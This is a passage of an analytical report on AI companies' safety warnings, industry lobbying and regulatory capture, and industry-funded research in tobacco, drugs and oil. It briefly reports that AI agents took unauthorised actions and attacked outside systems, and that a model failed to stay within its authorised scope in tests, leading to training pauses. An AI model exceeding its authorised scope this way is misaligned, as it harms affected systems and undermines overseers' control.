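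Some critics don't allege a plot, so arguing against one doesn't answer them. Serazio takes no position on intent. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story worked than that they secretly agreed on it. Even Dossier's very hostile *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* grants that most of the people sounding the alarm believe their own warnings, and objects that they want to be the gatekeepers.

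### Which sincere beliefs a company broadcasts

Alexander is probably right that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI believe their warnings, since they were afraid of AI before they could profit from saying so. But a company run by believers still decides which of its beliefs to publicise, when, and to whom, and these decisions can follow its interests even if every statement is honest.

Anthropic's share filing shows how hard it is to judge whether AI companies' warnings are sincere. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words in the filing's section on risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* puts the section at 93 pages, compared with 38 for SpaceX. US law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, so much of that length may be ordinary legal caution, though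 most reporters took it as a sign of extraordinary candour or extraordinary danger. thezvi went through the filing closely and concluded instead that Anthropic had played the danger down. In his reading, it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats misbehaving models as an ordinary engineering problem and tries to sound like a normal company.

He also found that Anthropic had told investors it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. Weeks earlier, Amodei had told the public that this "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". A person could hold both views, but each statement on its own gives a very different idea of the company's plans. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company has also listed Amodei's reputation among the risks to its business, so his public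 standing evidently has commercial value, whatever he believes.

The leaders of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews, while the parent company's leaders do not, according to a record of executives' statements kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on those risks. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that the biggest risk could be missing out.

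Altman's position on regulation has changed. In 2023 he urged senators to introduce federal licensing and outside audits. In May 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute also noticed a change in his tone, from "lights out for all of us" in 2023 to a prediction in 2025 that the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable". By November 2025 OpenAI was again describing the risks as potentially catastrophic and asking whether the whole field should slow down.

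The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in June 2026 the company maintained that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules. Altman then backed Amodei's call in September. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. In an accompanying post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman admitted that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about". The proposal relies on shared standards among developers, with OpenAI's preferred measure of capability as a starting point. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, it gives governments no specific role and doesn't specify who would verify compliance.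 By contrast, Altman had wanted a federal licence in 2023.

Altman may simply have changed his mind twice. By the time he endorsed pacing, his company's agents had attacked outside systems, which would make many people more cautious. His 2025 reversal on licensing is harder to connect with evidence about danger. AI models had become more capable since 2023, and the more obvious change was that a president opposed to AI regulation had taken office. Anyone who judged risk by Altman's views on licensing would have concluded that AI was safer in 2025 than in 2023.

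Kokotajlo, who now runs a safety advocacy group and advised Coxon before he resigned, believes the danger is real but thinks the companies' talk serves to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to address it. This accusation doesn't depend on the companies' motives. Coxon had called for a pause, and the companies answered with "pacing", which Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) calls the more anodyne term. If voters who might have demanded a halt now settle for evaluators and voluntary standards, the warnings will have protected the industry even if they were sincere. Kokotajlo could be wrong, though, about what would have happened otherwise. Trump had rejected new rules of any kind, and without the companies' support there might have been no serious proposal for politicians to weaken.

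### The companies that reassure

Some executives play down the risk, and they have interests too. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, took a call from Trump on stage at a conference and agreed with him that there had been too much alarm. He said companies can choose to pace themselves. A slower race would mean fewer chip sales. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2024 that Meta concentrated on the risks it could see today, and LeCun, then his chief AI scientist, dismissed the existential threat as "complete B.S." Meta developed open models at the time, so reassurance suited its business. Zuckerberg did say he lost sleep over an untrustworthy company or government gaining sole control of very powerful AI, a worry that also suited Meta's business.

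A reader who discounts Amodei's warnings because he gains from alarm should apply the same standard to Nvidia's Huang, who gains from calm. Nvidia gains either way, since it bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the public one. Discounting both men does not settle whether AI is dangerous.

Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI helps in judging sincerity. Both develop closed models and needed enormous sums from investors. Yet in 2025 the warnings from OpenAI's Sam Altman softened, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei was on television "raising the alarm" about jobs. If revenue alone determined what executives say, the two should have sounded more alike. Conviction, or at least temperament, seems to account for some of the difference.

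### Promises, pauses and what they cost

The companies' conduct in 2026 ought to be a better guide to their sincerity than their statements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that the company sometimes does the right thing when it requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't.

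The worst item in Anthropic's record is its withdrawal of a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped the pledge when it rewrote its safety framework in February 2026, and under the new version it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) covered the change. Dropping the pledge may suggest that the company believes its own warnings. A company that expects its models to be safe can easily promise to pause, but the promise is harder to maintain once the company thinks it might actually have to stop. The withdrawal is therefore evidence against Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety on its own, but much weaker evidence about whether it is afraid.

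Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company did pause training of some unreleased models for several weeks that summer, after its models took unauthorised actions. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and they had to meet set security criteria before going back. This was a real expense, but a purely commercial management might well have made the same decision, because a company whose models have just taken unauthorised actions also has to think about lawsuits, customers and Congress.

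OpenAI's pause in September has the same weakness. The company said it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. That month Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also abandoned its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Holding back a model nearly ready for sale is a more tangible sacrifice than a pause, although businesses might not have wanted an assistant that ignored its limits.

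Anthropic's next delay is more informative. On 19 November, the day its shares began trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Eleven days later he disclosed that the company had postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's files better and improve its behaviour. He said that no incident had prompted this (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Six weeks is a substantial part of a lead because, as he noted, the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The announcement also couldn't help sell the new shares, because Anthropic had already sold them.

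There are still reasons for caution. The delay may also have had ordinary technical causes, and outsiders mostly have to take Anthropic's word for when the run would otherwise have started. Smaller research projects continued during the delay. Amodei also announced that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it to improve later models, though he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Diario TI reports that he presents the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic can drop them as it dropped the pledge. The founders will keep control through a special class of shares, which should make it harder for investors to force the company to drop these steps, but the founders could still choose to do so.

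Anthropic's stated strategy makes its sincerity unusually hard to test. Amodei believes a careful company among the leading AI developers can influence the others to adopt better practices, and that this works best if it leads. On that theory, building a more powerful model, delaying one and raising $81.3 billion all serve safety. He acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. An outsider could tell whether fear or ambition drives the company only from cases where the two would lead it to act differently, and there are very few such cases under this theory.

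Coordination might provide a test of sincerity. Amodei wants developers to slow down together, partly because they could then do so "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is a reasonable response to a race that no company dares to leave unilaterally, but it would also keep the leading companies ahead. thezvi, following a request by Alexander, wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. Amodei has called a pause both infeasible and undesirable, citing authoritarian rivals, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. If he would accept a pause on those terms, Anthropic keeps building because of competition. If he would still refuse, he has decided that the benefits justify the remaining danger, and people who bear that danger but have no stake in the company may reasonably want a say in the decision.

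## How does the industry influence public debate and lawmaking?

Any say that people outside the AI companies have in how the technology develops will come mostly through legislatures and government agencies. Much of what the companies do there is private, so researchers have studied it indirectly, by interviewing people who work in policy, coding news stories, counting the sources in letters to regulators and reading transcripts of hearings.

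### Access, jobs and money

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, most of them American. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. In each of the 17 interviews, they showed the expert a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

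| Channel | How it works | Interviews naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering officials towards certain problems, measures or solutions | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing research through money and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding some facts and publicising others | 9 |
| Status | Drawing on the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
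| Media capture | Influencing what journalists report | 7 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can read | 1 |

These numbers reflect what experienced observers noticed, which may differ from what works. For example, a dinner is easier to notice than a fact that a company never disclosed. The experts also chose from a list the interviewer gave them, and many worked for groups that compete with companies for officials' attention. Still, information overload, the channel closest to Wagner's theory of information capture, came up only once.

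One of the experts said that elected officials more or less have to meet lobbyists because refusing would look like a snub. Trade associations generally lobbied against any rules for general-purpose AI, and officials may take an association's position for the consensus of an industry. A company can therefore support regulation in its own name while its association opposes it. Wei and colleagues add, citing press reports, that many companies that favoured regulation in public were much less supportive in private.

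Companies also hire people who used to work in government. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a co-founder of the AI developer Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted it. In Washington, a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, left for a policy job at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. The second seat may have had nothing to do with the aide, but former aides presumably have easier access to their old colleagues.

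Industry accounts for most AI lobbying in the early figures. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and industry had hired 85 per cent of those lobbyists, according to a count that Wei and colleagues cite. In Brussels that year, 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with industry. These figures measure only access, so they don't show what anyone asked for. "Industry" also covers companies with different aims, including some that buy AI and want its developers to carry more of the legal burden.

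Election money was a minor theme in early 2024, when four of the experts called donations and gifts important and another expected them to become so. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had recently announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who didn't. One expert said many elected officials took this to mean that the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI. The firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later backed a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. The super PAC was set to promote industry-friendly policies before the November 2026 midterm elections.

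The expert's remark suggests that election spending totals can understate the effect of money on lawmaking. For example, a legislator might drop a bill after hearing that a rich opponent may run in the next race, before anyone has spent anything. The totals can also overstate influence, because donors often back candidates who already agree with them. Companies that want stricter rules can use the same methods.

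### The arguments companies make

Agenda-setting topped the experts' list because it determines which questions officials ask. Companies told policymakers that regulation would let China win an "AI arms race", or that safety and innovation were opposites. They also pressed for rules on particular uses of AI instead of the underlying models, which would shift some duties from developers to hospitals and employers. Some experts thought that voluntary commitments such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy could also set the agenda, by giving officials a ready-made idea of what regulation should contain.

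A former congressional staffer described a subtler method, in which companies move an argument into technical detail. The staffer compared it to disputing military strategy using the military's own statistics, which the military knows better and can always add to. Wei and colleagues point out that officials do need technical knowledge to write workable rules, so a company that supplies it may be both helping them and gaining an advantage.

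Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. One of them, an economist, thought that regulatory barriers to entry hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. These views are some evidence against the popular theory that large developers want strict rules mainly to keep out small ones, but they date from a time when few such rules were expected.

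Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found 249 instances of mechanisms of regulatory capture in 100 news articles. Their paper, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, lists 27 such mechanisms, ranging from lobbying and bribery to conference sponsorship and disregard for existing law. Twenty-five of the articles came from a pool that researchers had been sharing in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around four events: the British AI summit of 2023, the last negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and the summits in South Korea in 2024 and France in 2025.

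The researchers also recorded the accompanying arguments, which appeared in 49 articles. They sorted these into 11 kinds, none of which was a warning of catastrophe. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15), then appeals to the national interest (such as the danger of falling behind a rival country) and appeals to competitiveness (12). Less common arguments included claims that lawmakers don't understand the technology and that rules should wait until it matures.

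This complicates the claim that frightening people is the industry's main tool. The sample includes stories from around the British summit, when talk of extreme risk peaked, yet the researchers mostly found arguments that almost any industry, including carmakers and banks, makes against regulation.

However, the method may have missed some arguments about catastrophic risk. Coders recorded arguments that appeared to justify capture, and these would mostly oppose regulation. If an executive asked for licensing because AI might kill everyone, the coders could have left that out or recorded it under "ethics washing", one of the mechanisms on their list. The ranking also depends on how finely the researchers divided the arguments, since "red tape", "innovation" and "competitiveness" are closely related.

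The choice of articles had a large effect on the results. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the private forum but in only 3 per cent of the Reuters stories. Researchers worried about corporate influence tend to share stories about lobbying, so the forum figure is a poor guide to the news in general. The Reuters figure is also a poor measure of how much lobbying takes place, because a wire service rarely learns about lobbying at private dinners. The researchers had also selected the Reuters stories partly by words in their headlines, such as "regulat", "antitrust" and the names of large companies. That may help to explain why evasion of existing law was the most common category apart from efforts to influence knowledge and public debate.

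The coding involved a lot of judgement, and another team could easily have reached a different total. Two people read each article separately. They listed exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, had at least one in common for another 44, and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. In one case, a coder had marked a partnership between Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of the government. The team then decided that coercion required an explicit threat.

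Many of the 27 mechanisms are legal and common, and finding one in a news story doesn't establish capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their study is most useful as a catalogue of tactics and a check on claims about which arguments the industry favours.

Journalists spread the companies' views partly by quoting them, which lets executives define the subject even when the reporter goes on to contradict them. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,000 articles on AI in which corporate figures were by far the most quoted, and nobody from civil society was among the top 25. Another study found that 67 per cent of quotations in *New York Times* coverage came from representatives of commercial technology companies and 6 per cent from civil society.

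In US Senate hearings on AI, the same people warned of disaster and argued against slowing down. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examined six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony. By one count in the paper, 10 of 16 participants represented the technology industry, though elsewhere it gives the number of witnesses as 21. Leach identified three ideas that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it for the sake of American values.

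Senators repeated some witnesses' claims in stronger form. At the first hearing, Sam Altman said that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification.

Altman also told the senators his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. Yet he said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the situation to a gold rush. Two witnesses at that hearing, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a letter asking for a pause. Blumenthal therefore accepted much of the warning but rejected a remedy proposed by some of the people giving it. Leach attributes this to the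 belief that AI is inevitable. Blumenthal may also have been judging realistically what Congress would pass.

Leach is less convincing about where the senators' ideas came from. The paper quotes William Dally of Nvidia saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, then quotes a similar remark by Senator Cory Booker. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have picked it up from Dally's testimony. The largest promise of benefits in Leach's examples came from Russell, an academic, who valued human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. The hearings show that senators and executives shared assumptions, but not that the executives supplied them, because American politicians were enthusiastic about technology long before there were AI companies.

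Reassuring claims about safety can also weaken oversight. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises an argument by Yew and Judge (2025) that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. In a hypothetical case, an agency is considering whether to require permission before a company launches a medical chatbot. The company reports that a new filter stops 99 per cent of dangerous answers, and offers to work with other developers on a standard for such filters. Even if everything the company says is true, the agency may then spend a year discussing whether 99 per cent is enough on a test the company designed, and never return to the question of permission. This resembles the technical detail that the former staffer complained about, and it suggests that reassuring safety research may help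 a company more with regulators than warnings of catastrophe do.

### What companies put in writing

Before a US agency issues a regulation, it usually has to publish a proposal, invite public comments and consider them. Agencies also ask for comments while still gathering information. These comments are a rare written record of what companies tell officials, and Tran and colleagues used them to look for information capture.

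The researchers collected comments from 40 federal dockets on AI (a docket is the file for one proposal or request for information). After removing duplicates, very short comments and supplementary attachments, they had 2,664 of the original 13,698 comments. They used an AI model to extract the sources each comment cited and checked its output against a sample marked by hand. They then compared the number of citations across types of commenter, adjusting for comment length and for differences between dockets and organisations.

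In texts of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, civil society organisations 2.3 times as many and government bodies 2.2 times as many. Only individuals cited fewer than businesses. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited over three times as many legal sources as businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies speak from experience and leave the legal case to their associations.

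Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. If companies were overwhelming agencies with technical evidence, their comments should contain more of it than other people's, but they contain less. Tran and colleagues also see a contradiction between how little evidence companies offer and the industry's demands for "evidence-based" policy, and they suspect these demands may be a way to delay regulation.

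The word "alone" matters because companies can also reach officials through lobbying, testimony and the press. The study is also a weak test of Wagner's theory because it holds length constant, which removes much of the difference in volume. A company's 100-page filing with 60 citations has fewer citations per page than a charity's five-page filing with ten, but the company's filing takes an official far longer to read. Tran and colleagues also left out the reports and papers that commenters attach to their letters, where a company trying to overwhelm an agency with information would put much of its material.

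Citations are also an imperfect measure of technical information. A developer can describe its own test results at length without citing anything, because it is the source. The business category also includes any company that submitted a comment, whether it builds AI, buys it or objects to it. The study shows convincingly that businesses in general do not cite more outside evidence in their comments, but it is weaker evidence on whether a few frontier developers dominate the technical discussion.

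Of the 779 commenters whose self-citation the researchers could examine, 55.8 per cent cited their own organisation at least once. Thirty-eight of them, including civil society groups and universities as well as companies, accounted for over half of all self-citations. Tran and colleagues think any risk of information capture through comments lies with a few organisations that repeatedly cite their own work.

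When businesses cited their own research, 64.1 per cent of those citations were to preprints, papers not yet peer reviewed. The figure was 48.6 per cent for civil society groups and 38.5 per cent for universities. An official reading a company's comment is therefore more likely to encounter research that no independent referee has examined. But the business figure represents 75 of 117 citations, and a handful of companies may have supplied many of them. Computer scientists of all kinds routinely publish preprints, and across all the research that commenters cited, the researchers found no reliable difference between businesses and others in the share of preprints. They present the self-citation result as a matter for further study.

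The paper's discussion makes the stronger claim that businesses most often refer to their own research, but its figures contradict this. Businesses' own work made up 15.6 per cent of the research they cited, compared with 40.3 per cent for universities. The true business figure could be somewhat higher, because the method detects authors' employers less well for websites than for research articles, and developers often publish reports on their own websites.

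Nobody yet knows how much these comments affected the rules. Many of the dockets have not led to a regulation, so Tran and colleagues could not test for influence. The earlier studies they cite, on other subjects, had mixed results. Some found that agencies respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. But a study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text. An agency may mention a company's comment mainly so that the company can't later claim in court that the agency ignored it.

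### Does the framing change minds?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three online experiments to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. The 10,800 participants were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

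One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate problems, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

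The headlines about existential risk made people take that risk more seriously, raising their rating of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In February they raised the rating of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points, although the June result was smaller and could have been due to chance.

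One result did suggest distraction. In May, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, this narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.051). The effect did not recur in June, when such readers' ratings were 0.11 points higher. The published figures for June imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of very roughly minus 0.2 to plus 0.4, which makes a large distraction effect unlikely in that experiment. However, the May experiment, unlike the June one, included Britons, and its participants rated one statement in each category, while those in June rated them all.

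Participants in June were more worried about immediate harms than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. They thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms and more likely to do so, though they rated the potential impact of the two about equally. Several years of warnings from famous executives had evidently not persuaded most of them that extinction was the greater concern.

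These experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which a reader who worries about extinction stops worrying about deepfakes. But participants saw only five headlines, and hearing the same story for years could have different effects. Participants could also give every danger a high score, whereas people with one vote or limited time to write to a senator have to choose among them.

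Public opinion about AI is fairly wary. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys from the United States and other countries which consistently find that most people are more concerned than optimistic about AI's effect on everyday life. Birhane and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 60 per cent of Americans said they would be uncomfortable with AI in their own health care, and a British survey in which 72 per cent said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI.

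Such answers suggest that complaints about red tape have not persuaded the public. But they are a poor measure of trust in AI companies, because a patient may dislike medical AI because he or she distrusts the hospital that uses it or the government that approved it. They also can't show whether the companies' warnings caused the concern, since people might have worried about their jobs and privacy even if no executive had mentioned extinction.

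### Why public opinion doesn't set the agenda

Warnings of catastrophe might distract a legislature even if they distract no ordinary reader. People can worry about two dangers at once, but a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose its subject. The chairman chooses it with advice from staff who hear from lobbyists far more often than from survey participants. When Kayser-Bril accused the industry of changing the subject, his main example was the president of the European Commission, whose attention Hoes and Gilardi did not measure.

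There is some evidence that officials' priorities differ from the public's. Most Americans are more worried than hopeful about AI. Migineishvili and colleagues found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI, and that 18 had published reports. The researchers coded the benefits and risks in each report and compared the risks with a large catalogue drawn from academic work. The reports called for balance but systematically gave more emphasis to benefits. Their discussions of risk tended to be brief and unspecific, and only partly matched the concerns of academic researchers.

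The industry may have contributed to this emphasis on benefits, but the same pattern could arise without it. A governor who sets up an AI committee often wants to attract investment, and the benefits of a new technology are easier to list than its harms. The emphasis on benefits also did not prevent legislation. The states had passed one law on AI by 2016 and more than 131 by 2024, and Congress rejected a proposal to stop them from passing any more for ten years. One study cited by Migineishvili and colleagues found that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws.

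Influence of this kind may work mainly by making some options seem unrealistic. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts: one by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction, a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to develop faster, and a statement by the Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on present harms. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that officials consider fewer choices when stories present AI's path as fixed. One text per camp is very little evidence, and they don't trace any of the three into a law. But Blumenthal's remark that a pause wasn't going to happen fits their argument. He didn't say that a pause would be harmful or that the public opposed it, and a legislator who thinks an option won't happen can drop it without examining whether it would work.

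A direct test would have to observe legislators. Researchers could count the hearing hours and bills that dealt with fraud, bias or job losses before and after a burst of warnings about catastrophe, and compare legislatures that heard the warnings with others that did not. They would also need to know whom legislators and their staff met during that period, but the lobbying records that Wei and colleagues cite show only the number of meetings, not what anyone said in them.

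## What happened when other industries studied their own risks?

Lawsuits, leaks and regulators' files have exposed private records from some older industries, so researchers know more about what companies in those industries knew and said. Tobacco, drug and oil companies paid for research into their own products, and outsiders have since measured how far the companies' accounts differed from the evidence.

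### The same literature, opposite conclusions

By the mid-1990s, scientific reviews disagreed about whether passive smoking harms health. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero tried to find out why in a 1998 paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995, graded the quality of each and checked whether its authors had ties to the tobacco industry. Authors with such ties had written 31 of the reviews, and 29 of those concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75.

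Barnes and Bero then controlled for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status. A tie to the industry was the only factor still associated with a verdict of "not harmful", and the odds of that verdict were 88 times as high for reviewers with industry ties. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 16 to 477, so the estimate is imprecise, but even 16 would be a very large effect. The reviewers could all read the same published studies, so the difference probably came from how they chose and weighed those studies.

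The paper can't show whether money changed anyone's mind, because the companies may have hired scientists who already doubted the danger. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, call this "industrial selection". When scientists honestly disagree, a company funds those whose views or methods suit it, then leaves them alone. Drug companies did this in heart research, funding scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective. The money helped those scientists become prominent. Selection can mislead readers as badly as bribery, and it is harder to expose because nobody has to behave dishonestly.

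### Well-run trials that favour the sponsor

Medicine offers far more evidence. Cochrane's review of industry sponsorship, whose senior author was Bero, drew on 75 papers. Together they compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies had favourable results more often than other studies, and they reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51). Their conclusions matched their results only 0.83 times as often (0.70 to 0.98). That interval just excludes 1, so the evidence of misleading presentation is a little firmer than AAFP's figure suggested.

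Cochrane's reviewers learned almost nothing about harms, the subject closest to a threat assessment. Four papers gave a ratio of 1.37, with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, and the reviewers graded this evidence as very low quality. The review therefore gives good reason to think that sponsored trials make products look more effective, but no comparable evidence about how sponsors report side effects.

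An older review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, found that the odds of an outcome favouring the sponsor were 4.05 times as high in sponsored studies as in others. The gap between this figure and Cochrane's 1.27 is smaller than it looks, because odds ratios exaggerate differences when an outcome is common. If half of independent studies favoured a drug, an odds ratio of 4.05 would mean that 80 per cent of sponsored studies did, which is 1.6 times the proportion. None of the 13 studies that examined methods found industry research to be of poorer quality. The review suggested instead that companies compared their drugs with unsuitable alternatives and that unfavourable trials went unpublished.

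A company can make a new painkiller look good by testing it against too low a dose of an old one, even if the researchers record every patient's pain correctly. The choice of what to measure also matters. In *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, Bero and colleagues examined 192 trials that compared statins, which lower cholesterol, with other drugs. They found that 189 measured only surrogate outcomes, which are easier measurements, such as cholesterol level, that stand in for what patients care about, such as avoiding a heart attack. Industry funded at least 95 of the trials, but only 20 of those papers disclosed the sponsor's role.

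*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares psychiatric trials in which different sponsors tested the same drugs against each other, so the choice of comparator can't explain differences in their results. Wyeth funded 14 trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. It did better in one of the three trials with other funding, ScienceBlog reports. Three trials are too few to support a conclusion, but the pattern held across the larger sample, where a drug appeared 49 per cent more effective when its maker sponsored the trial, according to Drug Discovery News.

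Oostrom found that most of the gap came from selective publication. She had expected the design of the trials or the choice of patients to explain it, but neither explained much. Her results show that a large bias can remain even when trials compare the same drugs. Because she held the comparators fixed, she can't rule out that choosing a weak comparator does harm too.

She suggests that pre-registration, in which researchers publicly record their plan before starting, may help. It doesn't ensure that they share their data, though. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry sponsors. The full protocol was available for 359 of them, but the paper classed the data as available for only 5. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of the trials that industry funded alone and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. Neither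 figure measures bias directly, because doctors are more likely to cite a trial of a drug that worked.

Not every study links sponsorship to a trial's conclusions. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* found no significant link in 67 trials of infant formula with added probiotics and similar ingredients. But 32 of 40 industry trials (80%) reached a positive conclusion, compared with 7 of 11 trials (64%) with other declared funding, and there were too few trials to rule out a substantial effect.

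Comparison is even harder when one company pays for most of the research. One manufacturer sponsored about two-thirds of the trials of a vacuum treatment for wounds, and *Negative pressure wound therapy* concluded that the available data were insufficient to judge the effect of sponsorship.

### Accurate forecasts and misleading statements

The clearest case of a company doing sound science while misleading people outside it comes from the oil industry. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications by scientists at Exxon and its successor, ExxonMobil. Twelve of these, from 1977 to 2003, contained a total of 16 forecasts of global temperature. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the forecasts, usually with academic partners, and took the other four from outside research.

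The researchers compared the rate of warming in each forecast with the rate observed later. They counted a forecast as accurate if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference included zero. Ten of the 16 passed this test, while four had predicted too little warming and two too much. Twelve passed a second test, which allowed for wrong guesses about future carbon dioxide levels. Between 63 and 83 per cent of the forecasts were accurate, depending on the test and on whether each graph counts as one forecast or several.

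Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, which compares a forecast's error with the error from predicting no warming at all:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of predicting no change)

A perfect forecast scores 100 per cent, and one no better than a prediction of no change scores zero. The company's forecasts averaged 67 per cent, and those from its own models averaged 72 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for a set of 18 academic and government forecasts.

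ExxonMobil's public statements were quite different from its scientists' predictions. A 1988 internal memo set out a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. Company scientists had predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. In 2004, the company still claimed that scientific uncertainty limited its ability to determine the human role. In 2013, its chief executive, Rex Tillerson, called climate models "not competent."

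Nobody could know in 1982 which forecasts would prove accurate, but the company's scientists had already estimated the uncertainty in theirs. On average it was 21 per cent either way, compared with 16 per cent for independent academics, and the range excluded the possibility of no human-caused warming. An executive could reasonably have questioned how much warming to expect, but suggesting that there might be none contradicted the company's own research.

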